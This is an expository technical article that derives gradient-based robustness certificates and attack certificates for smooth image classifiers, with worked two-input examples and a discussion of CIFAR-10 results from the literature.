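# Certifying a smooth classifier's robustness at a point from its gradient

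## What is being certified, and the quantities it takes

A classifier assigns an input, such as an image, to one of several classes. Most neural-network classifiers compute a score, or logit, for each class and predict the class with the highest score. An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to the input that changes the prediction. Robustness certification attempts to prove that no perturbation up to a given size can change the prediction for a given input. One family of certificates needs only three numbers for each competing class: the gap between its score and the predicted class's score, the steepness of that gap at the input, and a bound on how fast the steepness can change nearby.

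The term "adversarial examples" goes back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues' *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network mislabel it, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried. One of their handwritten-digit networks misread every training image after perturbations of about 0.058 per pixel, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, but made no errors under random noise of size 0.1. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi's *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) estimates that for a typical linear classifier with d input coordinates, random noise has to be about √d times as long as the worst-case perturbation to do any harm. For a digit of 784 pixels that factor is 28, so testing on noisy inputs is a poor measure of worst-case robustness. The problem remains current, and *Most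 Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes pairs of pictures that look identical to the human eye but get different labels.

### Attacks and certificates

The robust radius of an input is the distance from it to the nearest point where the prediction changes. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* that this definition does not use the correct label. A classifier can therefore be very robust at an input it misclassifies.

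An attack is a search for a perturbation that changes the prediction. If it succeeds, the length of the perturbation is an upper bound on the robust radius. If it fails, it gives no bound, because a better search might have succeeded. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) compares its attack with an older and cruder one, the fast gradient sign method, on the same networks. On the image classifier GoogLeNet, the older method needed perturbations about 25 times as large on average, relative to the size of the image, so using it alone would have made the network seem far more robust than it was. *DeepFool* notes that its own attack isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation either.

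A certificate is a proof that the prediction stays the same throughout a ball around the input. The radius of that ball, called the certified radius, is a lower bound on the robust radius. The bound holds against every attack, including those not yet invented, a property that *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) stresses for its own lower bound. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) note in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* that such a guarantee also covers accidental changes, such as noise or a failing sensor.

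Certificates usually give bounds because the exact radius is too hard to compute. For networks of ReLU units, which are piecewise linear, a solver can find the exact radius under some distance measures, but the computation scales poorly. This method doesn't work with smooth units, and Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, regard exact computation as effectively intractable. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) lists the most popular ways to get a lower bound instead: formal verification, randomised smoothing (which certifies an average of predictions over noisy copies of the input), and networks designed to limit how fast their scores can change. Gradient certificates are most similar to the last of these, but they also use the classifier's behaviour at the particular input.

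### One margin for each rival

Suppose the classifier predicts class i at the input x. For each rival class j, the pairwise margin is

mⱼ(x) = fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x),

where f stands for the class scores. Every margin is positive at x, and the prediction changes once any of them falls below zero. (Entesari and colleagues subtract in the other order, so their differences are negative for a correct prediction.) The scores themselves are the wrong thing to look at. Add the same function of the input to every score, and each score and its gradient may change a great deal while every margin and every prediction stays as it was.

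Each pairwise margin is smooth because it is the difference of two smooth scores. The smallest of these margins combines all the rivals into a single number, but it can have kinks. For example, if the input x is one-dimensional and two rivals have margins 1 + x and 1 − x, the smallest margin is 1 − |x|, whose slope jumps from +1 to −1 at zero. No finite number bounds how fast the gradient changes across that jump, so a method that needs such a bound cannot use the smallest margin.

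The prediction changes exactly where at least one rival overtakes class i, so the robust radius is the smallest of the distances at which the individual rivals do so. We can therefore prove a radius against each rival separately and keep the smallest, without weakening the result. This requires a gradient for every class, which takes substantial computation when there are a thousand classes.

### Norms and dual norms

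The size of a perturbation δ is measured by a norm, and the choice of norm is part of the claim. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.01 allows every pixel to change by up to 0.01 at once. Neither norm is a perfect model of human perception (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*), but each makes explicit which changes the certificate covers.

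The gradient then needs a matching measure. If a function is linear with gradient w, a perturbation v changes it by the inner product w·v. The dual norm of w is the largest such change over perturbations of size at most one:

‖w‖∗ = max w·v over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

For w = (3, −4) and ℓ2 perturbations, the best v points along w, and the dual norm is the Euclidean length, 5. For ℓ∞ perturbations, each coordinate can move by a full unit in either direction, so the best v is (1, −1) and the dual norm is the sum of absolute values, 3 + 4 = 7, which is the ℓ1 norm. So ℓ2 is its own dual, and ℓ1 is the dual of ℓ∞.

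The ℓ1 sum also helps to explain how invisible perturbations can change a score so much. In a linear score over 784 pixels where every weight is 0.1, moving each pixel by 0.01 in the harmful direction shifts the score by 0.784. A single pixel would have to move by 7.84 to do the same, but pixel values only run from 0 to 1. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued along these lines that neural networks are vulnerable mainly because of their linear character. Researchers had previously attributed the vulnerability to nonlinearity and overfitting.

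From here on, g is ‖∇m(x)‖∗, the norm of a margin's gradient at the input, taken in the dual of the norm that measures the perturbation. Using the wrong norm makes a certificate invalid. In the example above, an ℓ∞ certificate should divide by 7, and dividing by 5 instead gives a radius 40% too large.

### Two constants

The gradient describes the margin at one point. A proof about a whole ball needs something that holds across the ball, and two constants can supply it. A Lipschitz constant K limits how fast the margin changes:

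|m(u) − m(v)| ≤ K‖u − v‖ for all inputs u and v.

A smoothness constant β limits how fast the gradient changes:

‖∇m(u) − ∇m(v)‖∗ ≤ β‖u − v‖ for all inputs u and v.

K limits how steep the margin can be, and β limits how much it can bend. A linear margin has β = 0 however steep it is. If the margin is differentiable, the smallest valid K is the largest gradient norm anywhere. If second derivatives also exist, the smallest valid β is the largest size they reach, measured in the matching norm. Larger values are also valid but less useful. Both inequalities only need to hold in a region around the input that contains every perturbation the claim covers.

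Papers differ in which function they apply the smoothness constant β to. *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (Däubener and Fischer, 2022) defines L-smoothness for each score separately. The gradients of two scores can each change at rate L in opposite directions, and the gradient of their margin then changes at rate 2L.

*Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) orders possible bounds by the derivatives they use. The first uses the function's value and K. The second adds the gradient at the input and uses β. The third adds the second derivatives at the input and uses a bound on how fast they change. Certificates built from m, g and β are of the second kind.

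### The linear case

When the margins are exactly linear, no bound is necessary, because m and g give the robust radius outright. Let one margin have gradient w, so that m(x + δ) = m(x) + w·δ. By the definition of the dual norm, w·δ can never be lower than −g‖δ‖, and for any permitted length some direction reaches that value. The lowest margin anywhere within distance r of x is therefore exactly

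m(x) − r g.

If r is less than m/g, this is positive and the rival cannot win anywhere in the ball. If r is greater than m/g, it is negative, and some perturbation in the ball does hand the rival the win. The condition r < m/g is thus sufficient for robustness and, apart from the tie at equality, necessary as well. Taking all the rivals together,

robust radius = the smallest value of mⱼ/gⱼ over the rivals j.

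A rival class whose margin has zero gradient can be ignored, because its margin never changes. Hein and Andriushchenko obtain the same formula in the case where their general guarantee is tight.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the region where class i scores highest as a polyhedron whose faces are the flat boundaries with rival classes. The robust radius is the distance to the nearest face, which may not belong to the class with the second-highest score. For example, a rival with margin 2 and gradient norm 5 is at distance 0.4, closer than a rival with margin 1 and gradient norm 1, which is at distance 1.

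The size of the scores doesn't matter either. Multiplying every score by 10 also multiplies each m, g, K and β by 10, so the ratio m/g stays the same. The radius must also stay the same, whether the margins are linear or curved, because scaling all the scores by a positive constant never changes which of them is highest. A large margin or a small gradient alone is therefore not evidence of robustness.

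When the margin is curved, the ratio m/g is still easy to compute, but it only estimates the distance to the nearest boundary. Etmann and colleagues call this estimate the linearized robustness. They prove it exact for piecewise linear networks when the linear piece around the input extends to the nearest boundary, a condition they note real networks typically violate. In their ImageNet experiments, the median estimate still tracked the median distance found by attacks fairly well. This agreement is a good reason to use m/g to compare models, but it doesn't show that the estimate is accurate for a particular image.

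### A network with two inputs

A small example makes the gap visible. Take a two-class network whose single margin is

m(x) = tanh(2x₁) − 0.5 tanh(x₂),

where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function running from −1 to 1. At the input (0.25, 0) the margin is tanh(0.5) = 0.462. The slope of tanh(z) is 1 − tanh²(z), so the gradient is

(2(1 − 0.462²), −0.5) = (1.573, −0.5).

Its Euclidean length is g = 1.650, and the linear estimate of the robust radius is 0.462/1.650 = 0.280.

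With only two input coordinates, we can find the actual radius numerically. The decision boundary is the curve where tanh(2x₁) = 0.5 tanh(x₂), and its nearest point to the input, found by searching along the curve, is about (0.0147, 0.0587), at a distance of 0.2425. The same calculation for ℓ∞ perturbations uses the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. The worst point of any square around the input is a corner, because the margin always rises with x₁ and falls with x₂.

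| Norm of the perturbation | Gradient norm g | Linear estimate m/g | Robust radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 1.650 | 0.280 | 0.2425 |
| ℓ∞ | 2.073 | 0.223 | 0.200 |

The estimate is too high in both norms. In ℓ2 it exceeds the true radius by about 15%, so a ball of the estimated radius contains inputs of the other class and the estimate is not a valid certificate. A step of length 0.280 straight down the gradient lands at (−0.017, 0.085), where the linear model predicts a margin of zero but the true margin is −0.076. The direction is nearly right, since the margin along that line crosses zero at a distance of 0.2430, only slightly farther than the nearest boundary point. The error comes from treating the slope as constant, when tanh(2x₁) gets steeper as x₁ falls towards zero and the gradient norm grows from 1.650 to about 2.06 at the boundary.

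Curvature can also make the linear estimate too small, which is safe for certification. For the margin eˣ − 1 at x = 1, the linear estimate is 0.632 but the true radius is 1, because the margin flattens toward the boundary. We can't tell from m and g whether the estimate is too large or too small, since both describe the margin only at the input. A smoothness constant β limits how fast the gradient can change, so the gradient norm at distance t from the input is at most g + βt.

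## Proving that no adversarial example lies within a radius

At distance t from the input, the margin falls at a rate of at most g + βt in any direction. Over a distance r, it therefore falls by at most the integral of that rate, which is gr + βr²/2. If the margin over every other class at the input is larger than this, no perturbation of length r or less changes the prediction. A longer derivation gives the same inequality but treats the slope and the curvature separately, which makes it easier to see what the proof needs to assume.

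### The remainder of the linear model

Take one rival's margin m and a perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r. As t runs from 0 to 1, the point x + tδ travels in a straight line from the input to the perturbed input. The change in the margin is the integral of ∇m(x + tδ)·δ along that segment. Adding and subtracting the gradient at x splits it in two:

m(x + δ) = m(x) + ∇m(x)·δ + R,

R = ∫₀¹ (∇m(x + tδ) − ∇m(x))·δ dt.

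The first two terms of m(x + δ) are its first-order Taylor expansion, the same linear model used to derive the estimate m/g. The remainder R is the error of that model.

As in the linear case, ∇m(x)·δ is never lower than −g‖δ‖. For the remainder, smoothness limits the gradient's change between x and x + tδ to βt‖δ‖, and an inner product is never larger than the dual norm of one vector times the norm of the other (Hölder's inequality). Hence

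|R| ≤ ∫₀¹ βt‖δ‖² dt = β‖δ‖²/2.

The factor of one half appears because the gradient can change by as much as β‖δ‖ only at the far end of the segment, so its average change along the segment is at most half that.

Writing m for the margin at the input, the two bounds together give

m(x + δ) ≥ m − gr − βr²/2 whenever ‖δ‖ ≤ r.

The right-hand side is positive exactly when

g < m/r − βr/2.

If this condition holds for every rival class, the prediction cannot change within distance r. The term m/r is the slope at which a linear margin would reach zero at distance r, and we subtract βr/2 to account for curvature. If β is instead the constant for each score, the margin's constant is 2β and we subtract βr.

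The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For the example network, with β = 3.079, the right-hand side at r = 0.2 is 2.311 − 0.308 = 2.003. This is greater than g = 1.650, which proves that no adversarial example lies within that radius. At r = 0.24 the right-hand side falls to 1.556 and the condition fails, although no adversarial example lies within that radius either, because the nearest boundary point is 0.2425 away.

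### The certified radius in closed form

To find the largest radius that the condition proves, set m − gr − βr²/2 to zero and take the positive root:

r = (√(g² + 2βm) − g)/β.

Every smaller radius satisfies the condition. Multiplying top and bottom by √(g² + 2βm) + g gives an equivalent form,

r = 2m/(g + √(g² + 2βm)).

This version is better for computation when β is small, because the first one then subtracts two nearly equal numbers. As β goes to 0, the denominator goes to 2g and the radius goes to m/g, the exact answer for a linear margin. As g goes to 0, the radius goes to √(2m/β), which is finite because a margin that is flat at the input may still start to fall as soon as the input moves.

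Entesari and colleagues published this closed form as their Proposition 2.1, for all ℓp norms and with the minimum over rivals. Their logit differences have the opposite sign, so 2βm appears there as minus twice the constant times a negative number. They also weaken the assumption slightly. The remainder bound only compares the gradient at x with gradients at other points, so the constant only needs to cover those comparisons. They call this an anchored constant, and it can never exceed the ordinary one.

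How much does curvature cost relative to the linear estimate? Dividing the certified radius by m/g leaves

2/(1 + √(1 + 2s)), where s = βm/g².

The certified radius is 99.5% of the linear estimate at s = 0.01 and half of it at s = 4. A larger margin raises s because the linear model has to hold over a longer distance.

The certificate requires both g and β. In the example network, leaving out the gradient and using √(2m/β) would give a radius of 0.548, more than twice the true one. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) identifies a similar mistake in a published certificate based on the flatness of the training loss, where the gradient is taken with respect to the weights. Dropping the gradient term is valid only if the loss on that particular input is at a minimum, which generally doesn't happen at any finite weights with the usual cross-entropy loss. A small average gradient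 isn't enough, and the paper gives a case in which the gradients of three training examples cancel when averaged although none of them is zero.

### The example network

For Euclidean perturbations, the network has m = 0.462, g = 1.650 and β = 3.079, the largest size that the margin's second derivatives reach anywhere. The formula gives

r = (√(2.724 + 2.846) − 1.650)/3.079 = 0.2305.

The certified radius is about 5% below the true radius. Most of the remaining gap comes from using the worst curvature everywhere. The second derivative of the margin with respect to x₁ is −2.91 at the input but only about −0.23 at the nearest boundary point, so the margin bends much less near that point than the certificate assumes.

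An ℓ∞ certificate needs its own values of g and β. Here β bounds the gradient's change in the ℓ1 norm, so it is the sum of the largest second derivatives in the two coordinates, 3.079 + 0.385 = 3.464.

| Norm of the perturbation | g | β | Certified radius | Robust radius | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 1.650 | 3.079 | 0.2305 | 0.2425 | 0.280 |
| ℓ∞ | 2.073 | 3.464 | 0.192 | 0.200 | 0.223 |

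Often only an ℓ2 constant is available. Entesari and Fazlyab describe how to reuse it by keeping the ℓ1 norm of the gradient and multiplying the ℓ2 constant by the number of input coordinates. This is valid because a perturbation that changes each of n coordinates by at most r has a squared Euclidean length of at most nr². With two coordinates, the certified ℓ∞ radius drops only modestly, from 0.192 to 0.177. For a 784-pixel image of a digit, the curvature term becomes 784 times as large, which will usually make the certified radius too small to be useful unless β is tiny.

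### Only downward curvature matters

The constant β limits bending in both directions, but upward bending only makes the input safer. What a robustness proof needs is a number γ ≥ 0 such that

(∇m(u) − ∇m(x))·(u − x) ≥ −γ‖u − x‖² for every u in the region.

For a twice-differentiable margin, the inequality holds if the second derivative along every unit direction is at least −γ everywhere. Substituting u = x + tδ into the inequality and dividing by t shows that the integrand in R is at least −γt‖δ‖², so R ≥ −γ‖δ‖²/2. The rest of the argument still holds with γ in place of β. Any valid β is also a valid γ, so the best certificate from γ is at least as strong as the one from β.

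The gain can be considerable. The margin eˣ − 1 is convex (it never bends downward), so γ = 0 and its linear estimate at x = 1, 0.632, is a certified radius. A two-sided constant over the interval from 0 to 2 must be at least e² = 7.389, and with that constant the certified radius is only 0.407. In the example network there is no gain, because tanh bends downward as sharply on one side of zero as it bends upward on the other.

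For Euclidean perturbations, γ comes from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its smallest and largest eigenvalues are the lowest and highest second derivatives along any unit direction. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, bound these two eigenvalues separately. They use m for the lower bound, not the margin. If m = −2, for instance, then γ = 2, regardless of the upper bound. Their method then solves an optimisation problem instead of using the closed form, and can prove larger radii.

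Entesari and Fazlyab use a one-sided term in a different way. Translated to margins, their bound takes the downward curvature at the input itself, or zero if there is none, and adds a cubic term for how fast the Hessian can change:

m(x + δ) ≥ m − gr − cr²/2 − Lr³/6.

Here c is the downward curvature at x and L is a Lipschitz constant for the Hessian. In the example network, c is 2.907, slightly better than 3.079, but L is 16 and the cubic term more than cancels this improvement. The certified radius is 0.220. By their comparison, this bound is guaranteed to beat the one with β only up to a radius of about 0.03 here. Their remedy is to compute both bounds and keep the better one.

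### No larger radius follows from the same three numbers

A cleverer proof might be expected to get a larger radius out of m, g and β. It can't. Put the input at the origin and consider the margin

q(x) = m − gx₁ − β‖x‖²/2

with Euclidean perturbations. At the origin its value is m and its gradient has length g. Its gradient changes by exactly β per unit of distance, so β is a valid smoothness constant. Moving a distance r along the x₁ axis brings the margin to m − gr − βr²/2, the lowest value that the general bound allows, and it reaches zero precisely at the certified radius. Any step beyond that gives the rival the win.

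A two-class network with scores q and 0 would have this margin. A formula that takes only m, g and β as inputs returns the same radius for every network with those three values, so any larger radius would be wrong for this one. The same argument works for every other norm, using the margin m − g(v·x) − β(v·x)²/2, where v is a vector with dual norm 1. This margin falls just as fast in the direction where v·x equals ‖x‖.

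The quadratic curves downward as much as β allows, in the direction where it already falls fastest, and does so at every distance. Trained networks need not behave this way, so more information about the network can justify a larger radius. Useful information includes a tighter β, the Hessian at the input, or a Lipschitz constant K that rules out the quadratic's ever-steeper descent.

### Procedure and cost

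To certify an input x in a chosen norm:

1. Run the network at x and record the predicted class i and the margin mⱼ for every rival j. If there is a tie for first place, stop, because no positive radius is certifiable.
2. For each rival, obtain a smoothness constant βⱼ in the matching norms, or a one-sided constant γⱼ to use in its place. If the constants hold only within some distance D of x, record D.
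3. Compute the gradient of fᵢ − fⱼ at x for each rival, and take its dual norm gⱼ.
4. Compute rⱼ = 2mⱼ/(gⱼ + √(gⱼ² + 2βⱼmⱼ)). If gⱼ and βⱼ are both zero, the margin is constant and the rival drops out.
5. Take the smallest rⱼ, or D if that is smaller, and round down. The example network's radius is 0.23045 to five places, so a formal claim should state 0.2304.

No perturbation shorter than the resulting radius changes the prediction. To test a radius r fixed in advance, it is enough to check that r is no larger than D and that mⱼ − gⱼr − βⱼr²/2 is positive for every rival j.

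Once the constants are available, step 3 takes the most computation because it needs one gradient per rival, or 9 for a ten-class problem and 999 for a thousand-class one. By contrast, a classifier with a known Lipschitz constant needs only a single run of the network, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out in its survey of such classifiers. If a valid K is also available, some of the gradients can be skipped. A margin that changes at a rate of at most K cannot reach zero within a distance of m/K, so a rival doesn't need a gradient if its m/K exceeds the smallest radius found so far.

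### The nearest rival need not be the runner-up

As with linear margins, checking only the class with the second-highest score is not enough. Suppose that β = 1 for every margin, that the runner-up has m = 1 and g = 2, and that a class with a lower score has m = 1.5 and g = 5. The certified radii are

runner-up: √(4 + 2) − 2 = 0.449,

lower-scored rival: √(25 + 3) − 5 = 0.292.

The certificate for the input is therefore 0.292.

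The choice of β can change which rival class limits the certified radius. With β = 48, both radii are exactly 1/6, and with any larger constant the runner-up's is smaller. This happens because the radius is close to √(2m/β) when 2βm is much larger than g², so the gradient hardly affects it. A very loose smoothness constant therefore shrinks the certificate and hides which class is actually closest.

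With β = 1, reporting the runner-up's radius of 0.449 as certified would be both unproven and false. A step of that length directly against the gradient of the other rival's margin lowers the linear model of that margin to 1.5 − 2.247 = −0.747. The remainder can raise this by at most 0.101, so the margin there is negative and the prediction has changed.

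## Proving that an adversarial example exists

An input may still be robust at a radius where the robustness test fails. To show that it isn't, we have to prove that some perturbation within the radius changes the prediction, and the same three numbers are sometimes enough to do this. At distance t from the input, the linear approximation of a margin is off by at most βt²/2 in either direction. The robustness test counts this maximum error against the predicted class. To prove that an adversarial example exists, we instead count it in that class's favor and check whether the rival class still wins.

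### A step against the gradient

Take one rival's margin m, and let v be the direction in which its linear model falls fastest, scaled so that ‖v‖ = 1. By the definition of the dual norm, ∇m(x)·v = −g. For Euclidean perturbations, v points straight against the gradient. For ℓ∞ perturbations, v moves every coordinate by one unit, up or down, whichever lowers the margin. After a step of length t in this direction,

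m(x + tv) ≤ m − gt + βt²/2.

Suppose that no perturbation of length r or less changes the prediction. Then the margin is not negative at any point on this path up to distance r, so the right-hand side can't be negative there either. Dividing by t gives

g ≤ m/t + βt/2 for every t with 0 < t ≤ r.

This condition is necessary for robustness at radius r, so an input that violates it for even one rival is not robust at that radius. The sufficient condition, g < m/r − βr/2, has to hold for every rival.

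### Why the full step is not always the best test

Checking only t = r gives g ≤ m/r + βr/2, which is the sufficient condition with one sign changed. This check is weaker than it could be when r > √(2m/β), because m/t + βt/2 falls until t = √(2m/β), where it equals √(2βm), and then rises. Beyond that point, the check gets easier to pass as r grows, even though robustness at a larger radius is a stronger claim.

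For example, let m = 1, g = 3 and β = 2. At r = 1 the limit on g is 2, so the input is not robust at radius 1, and therefore not at radius 3 either. But at r = 3 the limit is 3.33, so the input still passes the test. This happens because the upper bound on the margin after a step of length t, 1 − 3t + t², is negative only for t between 0.38 and 2.62, and a step of length 3 goes past that interval.

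The stronger form uses the best step length available:

- if r ≤ √(2m/β), robustness at r requires g ≤ m/r + βr/2;
- if r is larger, it requires g ≤ √(2βm).

Entesari and colleagues avoid the same loss in their proof by minimising the upper bound over every step length up to the permitted radius.

### The attack certificate

The smallest t at which the upper bound reaches zero is

t = (g − √(g² − 2βm))/β = 2m/(g + √(g² − 2βm)).

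This distance is an attack certificate because the robust radius cannot exceed it. Its formula is the one for the certified radius with the sign of β reversed, and both approach m/g as β goes to 0. With several rivals, we compute the distance for each one that has a certificate and keep the smallest. We round up, whereas we would round a certified radius down.

The square root is real only if g² ≥ 2βm. If the gradient is smaller than that, the upper bound stays positive at every distance, so knowing m, g and β isn't enough to rule out that the margin levels off before it reaches zero. At equality, the upper bound touches zero without going below it, which proves only a tie. Entesari and colleagues include equality in their condition, but proving that the prediction changes requires the strict inequality.

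They published the formula for all ℓp norms and presented attack certificates of this kind as new, but Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert had derived the Euclidean version two years earlier, in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022). Their derivation is part of a proof about attackers who can only move the input within a chosen subspace, for instance along one fixed direction. In that setting, g is replaced by p, the length of the part of the gradient that lies in the subspace. Singla and Feizi had earlier posed the related problem of finding the lowest margin within a ball of fixed radius, which they solve by optimisation rather than in closed form.

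One of the examples in Dohmatob and colleagues, a ball, makes the existence condition easy to picture. Let the rival win inside a ball of radius 3, and let the input lie at distance 5 from its centre. Measuring x from the centre, we can take the margin to be (‖x‖² − 9)/2, so that m = 8, g = 5 and β = 1. The attack certificate is 5 − √(25 − 16) = 2, exactly the distance to the ball. Now restrict the attacker to one straight line, at an angle θ to the direction of the centre. Then p = 5 cos θ, and the condition p² ≥ 16 requires cos θ to be at least 0.8. At any wider angle the line misses the ball altogether, so there is no adversarial example to find. (Their own working for the ball drops a factor of one half, which puts the linear estimate m/g above the true distance. It is 1.6 here, below the true 2, as it has to be for a convex margin.)

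### What the proof requires of β

A vulnerability proof asks less of β than a robustness proof does. It only compares the gradient at x with gradients on the segment from x to x + tv, so β doesn't have to hold in other directions. Downward bending only helps the attacker, so we can replace β with any number μ ≥ 0 such that

(∇m(u) − ∇m(x))·(u − x) ≤ μ‖u − x‖² for every u on the segment.

A margin that never bends upward has μ = 0, and its linear estimate m/g is then an attack certificate.

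To apply to real images, an attack certificate must also establish that x + tv is a valid image. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a step along v may push some of them outside that range. A robustness certificate doesn't need this check, because it covers every valid image in the ball as well as some invalid ones.

ReLU networks have kinks, so they generally have no finite β. For them, Dohmatob and colleagues assume instead that the gradient changes by at most ω within a distance D. The margin then falls at a rate of at least g − ω along v, so the robust radius is at most m/(g − ω), provided that g exceeds ω and this bound is no larger than D. The attacks in their experiments flipped at least as many inputs as this theory predicted. The neural networks they tested all use ReLU units, so the experiments don't test the formula with β.

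### Two conditions and the band between them

Yang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, offer "sufficient and necessary conditions" for ensembles of networks. In ordinary logic that phrase can mean a single test which settles every case. Gradient certificates provide two separate tests. For one rival and a radius r up to √(2m/β):

- if g < m/r − βr/2, the rival cannot win within distance r;
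- if g > m/r + βr/2, the rival wins somewhere within distance r;
- if g lies between these limits, the three numbers don't settle the matter.

The undecided band has width βr. It disappears only when the margin is linear (β = 0), and both tests then compare g with m/r. When r > √(2m/β), no gradient is small enough to prove robustness, and every g from 0 to √(2βm) is undecided.

Could a cleverer test narrow the band? Not with the same information. The quadratic margin that ruled out a larger certified radius has a counterpart that bends upward:

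m − gx₁ + β‖x‖²/2.

Both margins have the same m, g and β, but the upward-bending one reaches zero at the attack certificate, or never if there isn't one. Whenever g is inside the band, the rival wins within distance r under the downward-bending margin but not under the upward-bending one. A test based only on m, g and β must give the same result for both, so it would be wrong about one of them.

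### How far off the linear estimate can be

Dividing both certificates by m/g leaves a single quantity, κ = 2βm/g²:

2/(1 + √(1 + κ)) ≤ (robust radius)/(m/g) ≤ 2/(1 + √(1 − κ)).

The left-hand bound always holds, and the right-hand one needs κ ≤ 1.

| κ | Certified radius ÷ (m/g) | Attack certificate ÷ (m/g) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.998 | 1.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.976 | 1.026 |
| 0.5 | 0.899 | 1.172 |
| 0.9 | 0.841 | 1.519 |
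| 1 | 0.828 | 2 |

When κ is at most 1, the robust radius lies between about 0.83 and 2 times the linear estimate m/g. With several rivals, the same range applies to the smallest mⱼ/gⱼ as long as κ is at most 1 for every rival. The factor of 2 can't be lowered, because as the rival's ball in the earlier example shrinks towards a point, the distance to it approaches 5 while the linear estimate approaches 2.5.

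Dohmatob and colleagues apply the simpler cap of 2m/g to a whole data set. Every input with κ below 1 and m/g at most r/2 has an adversarial example within distance r. The share of inputs that meet both conditions is therefore a lower bound on the share an attacker can flip, and we can compute it without searching for perturbations.

### The example network

For Euclidean perturbations, the example network has g² = 2.724, and the global constant β = 3.079 gives 2βm = 2.846. So κ is 1.04, slightly over the limit, and there is no attack certificate at any distance, even though the nearest boundary point is only 0.2425 away. Any value of β below about 2.947 would have given a certificate.

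Upward bending near the input is much weaker than the global constant allows for. Within distance 0.31 it is at most 0.942, a bound that comes from the second derivatives in that region. Using 0.942 for μ gives

t = (1.650 − √(2.724 − 0.871))/0.942 = 0.307.

The step of 0.307 is shorter than 0.31, so it stays inside the region where the constant is valid. A step of 0.32 would have left that region and proved nothing. The certified radius gives the lower bound and this step gives the upper bound, so the robust radius is between 0.2305 and 0.307.

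For ℓ∞ perturbations, the global constant is already good enough to prove that an adversarial example exists. Switching from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ replaces the gradient's Euclidean norm with its ℓ1 norm, which increases the norm by a larger factor than the constant increases, so κ drops to 0.75.

| Norm | Constant used for the attack certificate | κ | Certified radius | Robust radius | Attack certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
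| ℓ2 | 3.079, everywhere | 1.04 | 0.2305 | 0.2425 | none |
| ℓ2 | 0.942, upward only, within 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.2305 | 0.2425 | 0.307 |
| ℓ∞ | 3.464, everywhere | 0.75 | 0.192 | 0.200 | 0.297 |

Unlike a robustness certificate, an attack certificate is easy to check because it includes the perturbation. A Euclidean step of 0.307 along v lands at (−0.043, 0.093), where the margin is −0.131, so the rival wins. The margin already crosses zero at a distance of 0.2430 along that line. Whenever an attack certificate exists, the margin must reach zero on this line at or before the certified distance, so a sufficiently fine search along the line always does at least as well as the certificate. However, the formula needs no search and can be used in further proofs, such as the bound on the share of inputs an attacker can flip.

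### Attack certificates on CIFAR-10

Entesari and colleagues computed attack certificates on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 test images. Their network had six fully connected layers and was trained to keep its curvature bound low. They allowed perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 36/255, or about 0.141, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

They also ran projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated gradient steps and returns to the permitted ball whenever a step leaves it. The robust accuracy in the table is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget.

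| Measurement | Share of test images | What it says about robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without perturbation | 56.19% | upper bound |
| Correct and certified robust | 47.16% | lower bound |
| Correct under the PGD attack | 48.46% | upper bound |
| Correct, minus attack certificates within budget | 49.74% | upper bound |

The last row comes from 808 images with an attack certificate at some distance. For 645 of them, that distance was within the budget. Removing those 645 from the 5,619 correctly classified images leaves 4,974, or 49.74% of all the images. The certificates alone therefore place robust accuracy between 47.16% and 49.74%, with 258 images undecided. Entesari and colleagues call this undecided share the certification gap.

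PGD had already given a tighter cap, however. It changed the prediction on 773 of the correctly classified images, leaving only 130 undecided. A successful attack is as conclusive as an attack certificate, so the certificates didn't narrow the range of 47.16% to 48.46%. Entesari and colleagues argue that an image with a certificate doesn't need to be attacked. That saves some computation, but PGD still has to run on every image that has no certificate within the budget, which here was most of them.

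On a network trained for low curvature, only 14% of the correctly classified images had an attack certificate at any distance. The method certified no image as robust at this budget on a network of the same shape with standard training. The curvature bound for that second network was probably much too large for attack certificates as well.

### One fixed perturbation

So far we have asked whether any perturbation up to a given length changes the prediction. Däubener and Fischer ask whether one particular perturbation δ does. For an ordinary network, we could answer this by running it on x + δ. But they study stochastic networks, whose predictions average the outputs of several randomly drawn networks. The attacker computes δ from one set of draws and the classifier labels x + δ using another, so the attack is slightly misdirected.

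Let m and g be the margin and the Euclidean gradient norm under the second set of draws, and let α be the angle between δ and the direction −∇m(x). If the scores are linear, the margin at x + δ is exactly m − g‖δ‖ cos α. The prediction survives if and only if

m/(g cos α) > ‖δ‖

for every rival with cos α > 0. A rival with cos α ≤ 0 can't overtake class i however long δ is. When δ points straight against the gradient, the left-hand side is the familiar m/g, and at an angle of 60° it is twice as large. Misdirection doesn't change the robust radius, though. A better-aimed perturbation only slightly longer than the smallest m/g would still succeed against the same draws.

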